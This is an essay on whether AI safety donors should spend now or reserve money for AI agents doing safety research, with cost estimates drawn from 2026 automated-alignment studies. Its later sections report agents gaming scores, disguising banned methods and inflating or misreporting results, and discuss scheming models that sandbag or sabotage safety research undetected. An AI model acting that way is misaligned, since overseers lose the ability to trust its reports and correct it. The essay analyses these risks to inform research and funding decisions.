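# Whether to spend philanthropic AI safety money now or save it for cheap AI research labor

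## The decision and the money at stake

AI safety philanthropy is the money that foundations and private donors give to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. So far nearly all of it has paid people, but AI systems can now do some research themselves. A donor with one billion dollars for safety can therefore fund researchers and organizations today, or hold most of the money for a few years and then pay for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction) to do the research.

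A *reserve* is money that a donor has set aside for AI safety but has chosen not to grant yet. *AI research labor* is research that AI agents do, with the donor paying for computing time or model access instead of salaries. The argument is over what share of the capital to give in each of the next few years and what share to keep for a time when AI research labor may be cheap and good. Hardly anyone proposes to spend everything now or hold everything back.

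### What safety money buys today

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, but a model that scores well may still have learned something they did not want. Safety research tries to prevent that, and to detect it when prevention fails. *Alignment* researchers look for ways to train models to have the aims their developers intended. *Interpretability* researchers study the computations inside a model to work out what it is doing and why. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities before release. *Control* researchers design ways to get useful work from a model while limiting the damage it could do even if its aims are bad, for instance by having a second, more trusted model check its output. Many donors also count policy analysis, advocacy and defenses against engineered diseases as safety work.

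Most of the cost of AI safety work is wages. Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. In October 2025, she told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that more than 80% of the funder's grant money went to salaries. That is a spoken figure from one funder, but it fits the work, which is mostly thinking, writing and programming. By then, Open Philanthropy was also buying AI subscriptions and usage credits for many of its grantees, so the shift from paying people to paying for AI had already begun on a small scale.

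Relying on salaried researchers also limits how fast a funder can grow the field. Doubling the amount of research takes roughly twice as many capable people. Someone has to find and vet them, and they have to leave other jobs, choose projects and learn to work together. More money does little to speed up these steps.

### What it might buy later

Training a model is a large one-time expense. *Inference* is running the trained model to do work. Every answer or line of code takes time on specialized chips, so the cost of inference rises with the amount of work. Outsiders usually buy inference through a company's API, which lets their software send requests to the model, and the company bills them for usage. They can also rent chips and run a model that its developer has released for download.

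Cotra suggested that within a few years AI systems might be better than most of her employer's human grantees, and that most of the money should then go to API credits or rented chips, possibly billions of dollars at short notice. A grant would become more like a purchase, and a funder who wanted twice as much research could, in principle, order it the same day.

The moment Cotra had in mind comes early in an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and so make AI progress much faster. Progress speeds up through a feedback loop in which AI systems find a better training method, the method produces more capable AI systems, and those systems are better at finding the next method. At first the loop would involve only software, and chips and the factories that make them would still depend on people until AI systems and robots took over that work too. Cotra thought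 that going from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI would take about a year if nobody slowed it down, and she would much prefer that it take ten or twenty.

Cotra uses *crunch time* to mean the months or few years when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research but is not yet beyond human control. This period is attractive to donors because AI agents are very capable and people can still act on what the agents find. The *buying window* is the period from when AI labor becomes useful for safety research until more research no longer changes the outcome. It may open well before crunch time. Cotra said that crunch time is only partly special, and that funders should certainly not put off all action until then.

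Many informed people doubt that this will happen quickly. Cotra and her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described opinions ranging from AI adding 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth to peak growth of 1,000% a year or more. People at the low end cite the past 150 years, in which electricity, television and computers arrived without lifting growth in rich economies much above 2%. People at the high end cite a longer history in which growth itself accelerated, and argue that AI could create a feedback loop in which more workers produce more ideas and more ideas produce more workers. A reserve meant for crunch time is partly a bet on the second view, and if the first is right, the money could go unspent for a very long time.

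### Who has the money

Nonprofits that work on AI safety spend about $1 billion a year. Donors could give far more, but the amount is uncertain. In spring 2026, two informed guesses were almost $100 billion and about $40 billion at valuations of the time, and the people who made them had not resolved the difference. Most of the money in the larger guess was Anthropic stock, so its dollar value has probably risen since the company went public. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 hiring notice by a Coefficient Giving staff member, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to place tens of billions of dollars in AI safety and governance within several years. That total includes investments as well as gifts, and someone recruiting grantmakers has a reason to stress how much money is available. Still, it is of the same order of magnitude as the two guesses.

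Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matters so much here because the founders and some of the employees who own shares in it have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good and has long treated AI as a priority. The company listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story, the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports a close of $88.91 on November 20, which would add about $8 billion to the value of the pledge.

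Very little of this is cash yet. The offering and the private share sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, but according to Zinner, only about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold. Almost all the rest belongs to the company, which intends to use it for general corporate purposes, including computing. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Their donations may be large after that. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that roughly half the staff take part in a company donation-matching program, and that early hires could get a match of three dollars for each dollar they gave. A spring 2026 forecast put safety giving at about $2 billion a year by the time the shares can be sold, which is double the current rate but still a small fraction of what the owners could afford.

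In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, so the fund could grow faster than the share price. Anthropic says that its safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company, because that work also has commercial value, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, such as help for workers whom AI displaces.

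The other very large holding belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times on the foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, making it the largest US charity by estimated assets. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of those assets, but it had started the year with $14 million and received the stake only in a restructuring that autumn. Its giving has since sped up. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that in the previous eight months the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the downsides of AI, and only part of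 the latter is safety research in the sense above.

On paper, the co-founders' pledge, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation come to roughly $350 billion for charitable purposes in general. How much of it will reach AI safety is uncertain, and other causes have strong claims to it. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influence many technology donors, told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a rare chance to act on extreme poverty. Coefficient Giving, a funder close to the safety field, already divides its money among several causes. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, formed it, and AsiaOne puts its giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion across global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, a grantmaker that funds mostly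 global health charities, to $1 billion, which is as much as all the AI safety nonprofits spend in a year.

Pledges can also take decades to become gifts. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, says few technology executives have given their fortunes away, although he expects donors who made their money in AI to give with more urgency.

### Five percent or fifty

The best-known case for saving most of the money comes from Will MacAskill, a philosopher and senior research fellow at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In a draft that Forethought shared with a few readers, he estimated that a large donor might want to give about 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. That figure comes second-hand from one of those readers, Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a program in which chosen individuals give away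 other donors' money. Its August 2026 reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues that the share should be more like 30 to 50%. MacAskill has made his case publicly in a podcast conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought presents as early-stage research. No written version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

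Both figures describe one large donor's budget. Applying them to all potential safety money shows how much the two positions differ.

| Share given before the end of 2029 | Donor with $1 billion | Pool of $40 billion | Pool of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (MacAskill's draft) | $50 million | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| 30% (Manifund, low end) | $300 million | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| 50% (Manifund, high end) | $500 million | $20 billion | $50 billion |

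About three years remain until the end of 2029. If every donor followed MacAskill's figure, safety organizations would receive between $0.7 billion and $1.7 billion a year, close to what they already spend. If every donor followed Manifund's range, they would receive between $4 billion and almost $17 billion a year, far more than the field has ever handled. The single donor with a billion dollars is choosing between giving about $17 million a year and giving $100 million or more.

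MacAskill still supports some giving in the meantime. Manifund quotes him as saying that opportunities worth funding now may total hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Forethought notes that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. His case for large donors to wait depends partly on very high expected investment returns. Manifund's reply depends partly on crowding, which means that one donor's dollar is worth less when other donors fund the same work.

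## What AI research labor costs and what it produces

The case for a reserve rests largely on the expectation that a dollar will soon buy much more safety research from AI agents than it buys from people today. To estimate that gain, a donor can take a piece of research, fix the standard that the finished work must meet, and compare two bills:

*gain per dollar = cost with people ÷ cost with agents, for the same work at the same standard*

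Comparing hourly prices alone can be misleading. If an agent-hour costs a fortieth as much as a researcher-hour but yields a tenth as much useful work, each dollar spent on the agent buys four times as much useful work. If the agent's work never meets the required standard, there is no gain at any price. The costs of both should also include the computing used in experiments and the people who define the problem and check the answer.

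The most useful numbers come from two 2026 studies of AI agents doing alignment research. Their authors work at or with Anthropic, which sells the agents, but they describe their methods in detail and report several failures.

### Ten known faults, five agents each

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents could fix common faults in small language models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose ten faults with existing public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. One is sycophancy, where a model drops a correct answer because the user disagrees. Others include deception, claims that a source does not support, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each fault, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of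 room to improve.

The agents, called *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each fault, four other agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five AARs then worked in parallel. In each round, an AAR read the survey and the other AARs' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. A separate Claude monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The AAR then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip, and sent it to an evaluator for a score. The rounds continued until the scores stopped rising, for up to 48 hours.

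The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*share closed = (trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)*

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the AARs tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. That mean is zero if any one share is zero, so an agent could not score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

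An agent that sees its scores hundreds of times can end up with a method that only works on those benchmarks. To check for this, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per fault from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. They also applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which improved too. Finally, they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to another over several turns to draw out bad behavior. The retrained models behaved better for almost every fault and conversation length. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues did not use its results to choose which methods to report.

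Another trial was closer to real AI development. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent tried to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and reached a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

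Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the researchers then implemented and scored these ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic puts the margin on deception at 20%. The winning human and agent methods for deception were similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

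This comparison is biased in the agents' favor. The researchers submitted a plan and could not revise it, while the agents adjusted theirs after every result. On three of the seven faults, every human idea either failed to score above zero or failed the check for damage to general ability, and one round of feedback might have fixed some of them. The winning agent method was also the best of roughly 150, and because the scores are noisy, its top score is partly luck. Chen and colleagues read the results as support for a division of labor in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not treat the results as a direct comparison of researchers and agents.

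All ten winning methods also made the models worse at following detailed instructions. For five of the faults, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The authors rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their samples were too small to catch drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitor reviewed all 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded 39 (2.4%) because the agent had cheated. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the winning methods came from an excluded run.

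For a donor, the most important limit is that every fault had several benchmarks for measuring success before the agents started. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the results did not generalize. The August results provide little evidence about how agents would do on *hard-to-supervise tasks*, meaning tasks that have no clear test of success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. These tasks include some of the most important problems in alignment.

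### The earlier study

Chen and colleagues built on an experiment from earlier in 2026 that Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The experiment dealt with one problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the training examples. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

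Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. That figure covers model training as well as inference, unlike the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues later reported.

Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800 before any computing. So the agents in the earlier study were probably not much cheaper than the people, but they got much further.

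The near-perfect score carried over only partly to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding problems, according to Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter. A second method worked on math but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they extracted too weak a signal from the model and that a better setup might have worked. Still, a donor who had paid for that method because of its benchmark score would have gotten little practical use from it.

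The two studies found different effects of human guidance. Wen and colleagues found that agents improved much faster when each one started from a different research direction. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that did not and found similar results. Chen's later agents ran on a stronger model and had a literature survey to draw on, and either advantage could explain the difference.

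### What a project costs in full

Chen and colleagues put inference at roughly $4 an hour for each agent, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost 5 × 48 × $4 = $960. That money bought about 150 methods that the agents had already coded, trained and scored, at a little over $6 each. One human proposal that took all eight hours cost 8 × $150 = $1,200, and it was a written plan that nobody had tried yet. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea, which cost about $130 in inference if all five were running.

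Inference is only part of the cost of fixing one fault, so the table adds the other main costs. The first row uses the authors' price, and the rest are rough estimates based on how they ran the project.

| Item | Basis | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inference | 5 agents × 48 hours × $4 | $960 |
| Chip time | 150 methods, up to an hour each for training and testing, at an assumed $3 an hour | $450 |
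| Checking the benchmarks | 6 benchmarks, 50 items each, at an assumed two minutes per item and $150 an hour | $1,500 |
| Building the setup | An assumed 160 hours at $150, shared among ten faults | $2,400 |
| Total | | $5,310 |

On these assumptions, people account for almost three-quarters of the cost, and free inference would lower the total by only 18%. Reusing the setup for a hundred faults instead of ten would lower it more, to $3,150 per fault.

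The table leaves out some large costs. It excludes the cost of building the public benchmarks, which other researchers had already done, and a donor who wants agents to work on a new kind of fault may have to pay for new ones. It also excludes careful review of the winning methods. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that agents' mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, so this review may be expensive.

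Experiments can also cost far more than half an hour on one chip. At the earlier study's $22 per agent-hour, 240 agent-hours would cost $5,280, excluding human work. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test of a fix could require a long, expensive run. Cheaper agents would reduce that cost only slightly.

### The work that stays human

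Suppose a project would cost $1 million with human researchers, and $100,000 of that pays for work that only people can do. If AI agents did everything else for free, the project would still cost $100,000, so they can cut its cost at most tenfold.

More generally, let *h* be the share of the original cost that must stay human, and suppose that agents make the rest *k* times cheaper. Then

*gain per dollar = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)*

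and the gain can never exceed 1 ÷ *h*. Computer scientists use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. The first column of gains below takes *k* as $150 ÷ $4 = 37.5, which assumes that an agent gets as much useful work done in an hour as a researcher.

| Share that stays human | Rest is 37.5 times cheaper | Rest is 1,000 times cheaper | Rest is free |
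|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27× | 91× | 100× |
| 10% | 8.1× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 30% | 3.1× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| 50% | 1.9× | 2.0× | 2.0× |

Once agents are as cheap as in the first column, further price cuts hardly matter unless people do only a very small share of the work. If a third of the work still needs people, a donor gains little by waiting for cheaper inference but could gain a lot by waiting for agents that can take over more of that third.

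In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that people are still needed to turn vague worries into precise questions and to decide which research directions matter. In March 2026 he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. He concluded that funders should stop paying for the capacity to carry out experiments, because senior researchers with good judgment would become more valuable. Based on their own experiment, Wen and colleagues similarly think the main bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without gaming them.

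The human work in a project may take few hours and still matter a great deal. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image-recognition model over ten weeks, choosing and running around a hundred experiments and using about 2,400 chip-hours. The paper lists only nine human interventions, but these included writing the research question, giving the agent access to the literature, telling it that it had stalled, and suggesting five new directions. The agent later tried versions of all five. Its progress had stopped for dozens of experiments and resumed around the time it gained access to the literature, although other parts of the setup changed at the same time. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how much each intervention contributed.

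Part of MacAskill's case for waiting is that AI workers would also remove the hiring bottleneck. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of research into hours.

This seems right for running experiments, but many copies of the same agent tend to have the same ideas. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy retrained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Adding agents to one problem will therefore probably bring diminishing returns, and a large budget would do better spread over many problems. Someone would have to define each problem and build a good test for it, so the funder would still need to hire people, though fewer and more senior ones.

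### Work without a ready-made test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested agents on the kind of work its staff do. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Epoch graded each result against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent.

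*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper still counts a 65% result as a failure, since Epoch would reject it or send it back if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

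Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

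Work that falls short of the standard can still save money, but much less than you would expect from the hourly prices. Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours, or $1,500, and a $10 agent draft saves two of those hours. The task now costs $1,210, so the same money buys about 1.2 times as much work. If checking the draft takes more time than the draft saves, the donor loses money.

A clear measure of success does not guarantee a good result either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 chip-hours and a numerical score to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both reported inflated results, so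 people had to check everything. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training also failed to match it, which suggests that the models struggled to carry out a difficult idea as well as to think of one.

The agents in the August study also had numerical scores, yet they did far better. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues chose small models with obvious faults that already had good remedies in the literature. In a single trial without the literature survey, the agents closed almost nine points less of the gap on sycophancy. Epoch's agents had no internet access and started from a strong existing method, so they needed a new idea. AI research labor already looks cheap for adapting known methods to problems with good tests, but it is much harder to show that it can yet replace people at finding new methods.

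Agents are improving quickly, so any such assessment may soon be out of date. Some of the older low scores are weak evidence about current models. In *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents given a research question from a published paper recovered less than half of its findings, on a scale that also penalized false ones. The agents ran on 2025 models such as GPT-5 and failed mostly at planning experiments and drawing conclusions. The November results suggest that judgment is still a weak point, though Fable 5.2 now meets most of Epoch's requirements.

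### What drives future prices

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A donor can learn little from the price per token alone, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. A better measure is the cost of finishing a task to a fixed standard, which is roughly the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If a cheap model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, a finished task costs $20. If another model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, a finished task costs $12.50. Both figures assume that someone can tell which attempts succeeded.

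Newer models can lower this cost by taking less time per task. On a benchmark of office-style computer tasks, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and scores 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75 minutes and scores 65.7%. List prices can also fall. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, considerably less than Fable 5.1. Customers can also pay double to get output 2.5 times faster, which could be worth a lot to a funder during crunch time.

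A donor's bill may not fall even if the price of work of fixed quality does. The best model usually costs more than one that is slightly behind, and for many jobs the improvement is not worth the extra money. Mowshowitz thinks that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, but its benchmark of fields where the most capable models are most valuable includes alignment. If the hardest safety problems need the newest model, a donor will keep paying top prices for them while routine experiments get cheaper.

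Prices also depend on how many agents the world's chips can run at once. This capacity grows as companies install more chips, as each generation of chips does more work, and as developers find ways to run a model with less computing. More capacity pushes prices down, but better agents attract more customers, which pushes prices up. If capacity grew fourfold in a year and demand at current prices grew sixfold, prices would rise even though each task had become cheaper to run. Demand could jump like this during an intelligence explosion, when AI companies would want the same chips for their own research. Funders who hold a reserve therefore have to allow for price spikes and for models that companies keep to themselves.

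## How far automated safety research can be trusted

Cheap research is worth buying only if someone can find the errors in it. A flawed result can do more harm than no result, because other researchers build on it and an AI company might rely on it when deciding to release a dangerous model. For some kinds of work, careful review could cost more than the rest of the research.

AI agents quite often misreport what they did. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in AI-written research, cites a 2025 benchmark whose creators found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. Models have improved since, but the problem remains. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that 17 models cheated unprompted in 30.5% of open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% of narrow tasks with a direct measure of success.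 How far automated safety research can be trusted therefore depends a lot on how much of it is open-ended.

### How honest agents could still mislead people

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the most detailed argument for caution in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They think that people could become confident that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI tries to sabotage the research and every agent does what its training taught it to do.

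Leading AI companies have described plans like the following. Researchers take an AI agent they have good reason to trust and put many copies of it to work on making its successor safe. From the results they compile an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the successor is to be *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next model. A mistake at any step carries over to later ones. If each assessment had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake over five generations would be about 23%.

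The tasks in this plan range from crisp to fuzzy. A task is *crisp* if experts can check the answer and will agree on it, as with a mathematical proof or a piece of code. A task is *fuzzy* if it has no clear standard of success, as with deciding what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost everyone can spot a bus in a photograph, though few people could define exactly what one looks like. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, even for experts. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether.

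A lot of alignment research looks well defined but involves judgment calls. An AI agent that tests a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Each choice may be small, but together they affect whether the experiment's apparent findings are valid.

Alignment needs more of this judgment than ordinary AI development does, because nobody can directly measure what they care about. Developers can train a model to write better code, test it on coding problems and try again, but they can't give a powerful model the opportunity to do serious harm and watch how it behaves. Researchers use *proxies* instead, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much a good result on a proxy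 reveals about how a powerful model would behave when it could do serious harm.

Human safety researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI mistakes will probably be harder to catch. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that survive training are the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no human colleague would make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test. Agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Some future solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow. Copies of one model also share the same training, so they tend to be wrong about the same things.

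Shared mistakes matter most when researchers combine many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and a safe model is three times as likely as a scheming one to pass the test in each paper. If the tests are independent, ten passes multiply the odds of safety by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. If the tests share a mistake, that estimate could be far too low.

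Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that there is a 10% chance this assumption is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes as easily as a safe one. Ten passes then improve the odds of safety only about tenfold, and the chance of scheming is still about 1 in 11. Another hundred papers that rely on the same assumption would barely change that. Even if all ten papers report their results accurately, a reader who treats them as independent would be far too confident.

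In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like these. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give up the aether, and the wrong theory had done little harm in the meantime. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct an overconfident assessment before it does harm, because deploying the model could be what exposes the mistake. Charlie Griffin, who contributed to the institute's paper, writes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that trying something for real and observing the outcome gives the most direct feedback, but is also the least safe way to learn about a dangerous model.

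This argument assumes that people take AI-generated research more or less at face value. If they know that some of it is wrong but not which parts, they may give all of it less weight. The main harm would then be wasted research. A million AI-written papers might change informed opinion only as much as a few thousand human-written ones. That would be much better than a catastrophe, but it would still eliminate most of the price advantage a donor was waiting for.

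### Deliberate sabotage

A scheming model could also deliberately do safety research badly, or *sandbag* (hide how well it can do the work). In 2025 Anthropic said these risks were worth addressing soon, because models able to automate much of AI research would also be the first to run important alignment projects on their own.

Review has to meet a higher standard if models might sabotage their research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that an employer's checks may catch honest bugs in an employee's code but not bugs the employee is trying to hide. Reviewers can also reject bad work without learning that the model could have done better. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers with 90 minutes per project did little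 better than chance at telling deliberately flawed safety research from honest work. Current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, however.

Donors can't avoid this risk by buying other kinds of work. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI would have similar reasons to do a bad job on defenses against engineered diseases, or on tools that help people reason, since both would make it harder for AI systems to take over.

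### The case that agents can do it safely

Carlsmith takes these problems seriously and still thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. His target is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts and that people can trust to do it. Such an AI is probably much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and it could then help align a superintelligence.

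Carlsmith's optimism depends on the kind of research. Some work only has to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Work in sciences like biology and physics takes more judgment, but researchers can keep testing their ideas with experiments, and experts have a good record of eventually agreeing. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, no experiment can settle the question in time, and people keep disagreeing. Carlsmith thinks much of today's alignment research resembles biology or physics. It has some advantages over them, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and run experiments at computer speed.

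People can also judge research by the process that produced it. Most readers can't check a string theory textbook line by line, but they can find out who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. For AI, this means studying how a model behaves on tasks people can check and using the results to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't.

Carlsmith wants automated researchers to run huge numbers of such studies. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields reach the right answers with its help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which tools help people find them. If this works, agents whose experiments people can check would help people learn when to trust agents on conceptual questions.

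AI companies also want trustworthy AI work in medicine, engineering and business, so they have commercial reasons to solve parts of the same problem. Carlsmith warns that their solutions may arrive too late in an intelligence explosion, and that failure does more harm in alignment. A company may not recover from a flawed safety assessment as it usually can from a failed training run. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can always judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but have to rely on human judgment for alignment.

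Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that much safety work is already engineering with measurable results. Researchers can measure how well a weak supervisor trains a strong model, how often an automated auditor gets a model to misbehave, and how often an attacking AI gets past safeguards. Agents can then work on improving those numbers, as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did for ten known faults. Leike also says his team spends only a very small part of its alignment research time on decisions that require research taste. If agents have poor taste, people could let them try many ideas, pick out the interesting findings and have the agents replicate those many times.

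Replication catches chance errors but not errors that every copy of a model makes. A reader's reply to *Alignment is not solved* raises this problem and adds that every long task involves fuzzy choices throughout, so nobody can check them separately. Leike himself says that for much of 2025 Anthropic directed its research on supervising stronger models toward hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Current methods also depend on people being able to read and understand what models do. Once people can't, researchers will be improving scores that they have no good way to check.

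Carlsmith and Leike are mostly optimistic about experiments, while Bowkis and colleagues worry most about combining the results into a decision, so both sides could be right. Carlsmith agrees that this step is partly conceptual. The main question is whether it can stay small enough for people to do themselves. They can probably manage if a few decisive experiments can show that a model is safe, but probably not if the answer depends on weighing thousands of AI-written papers.

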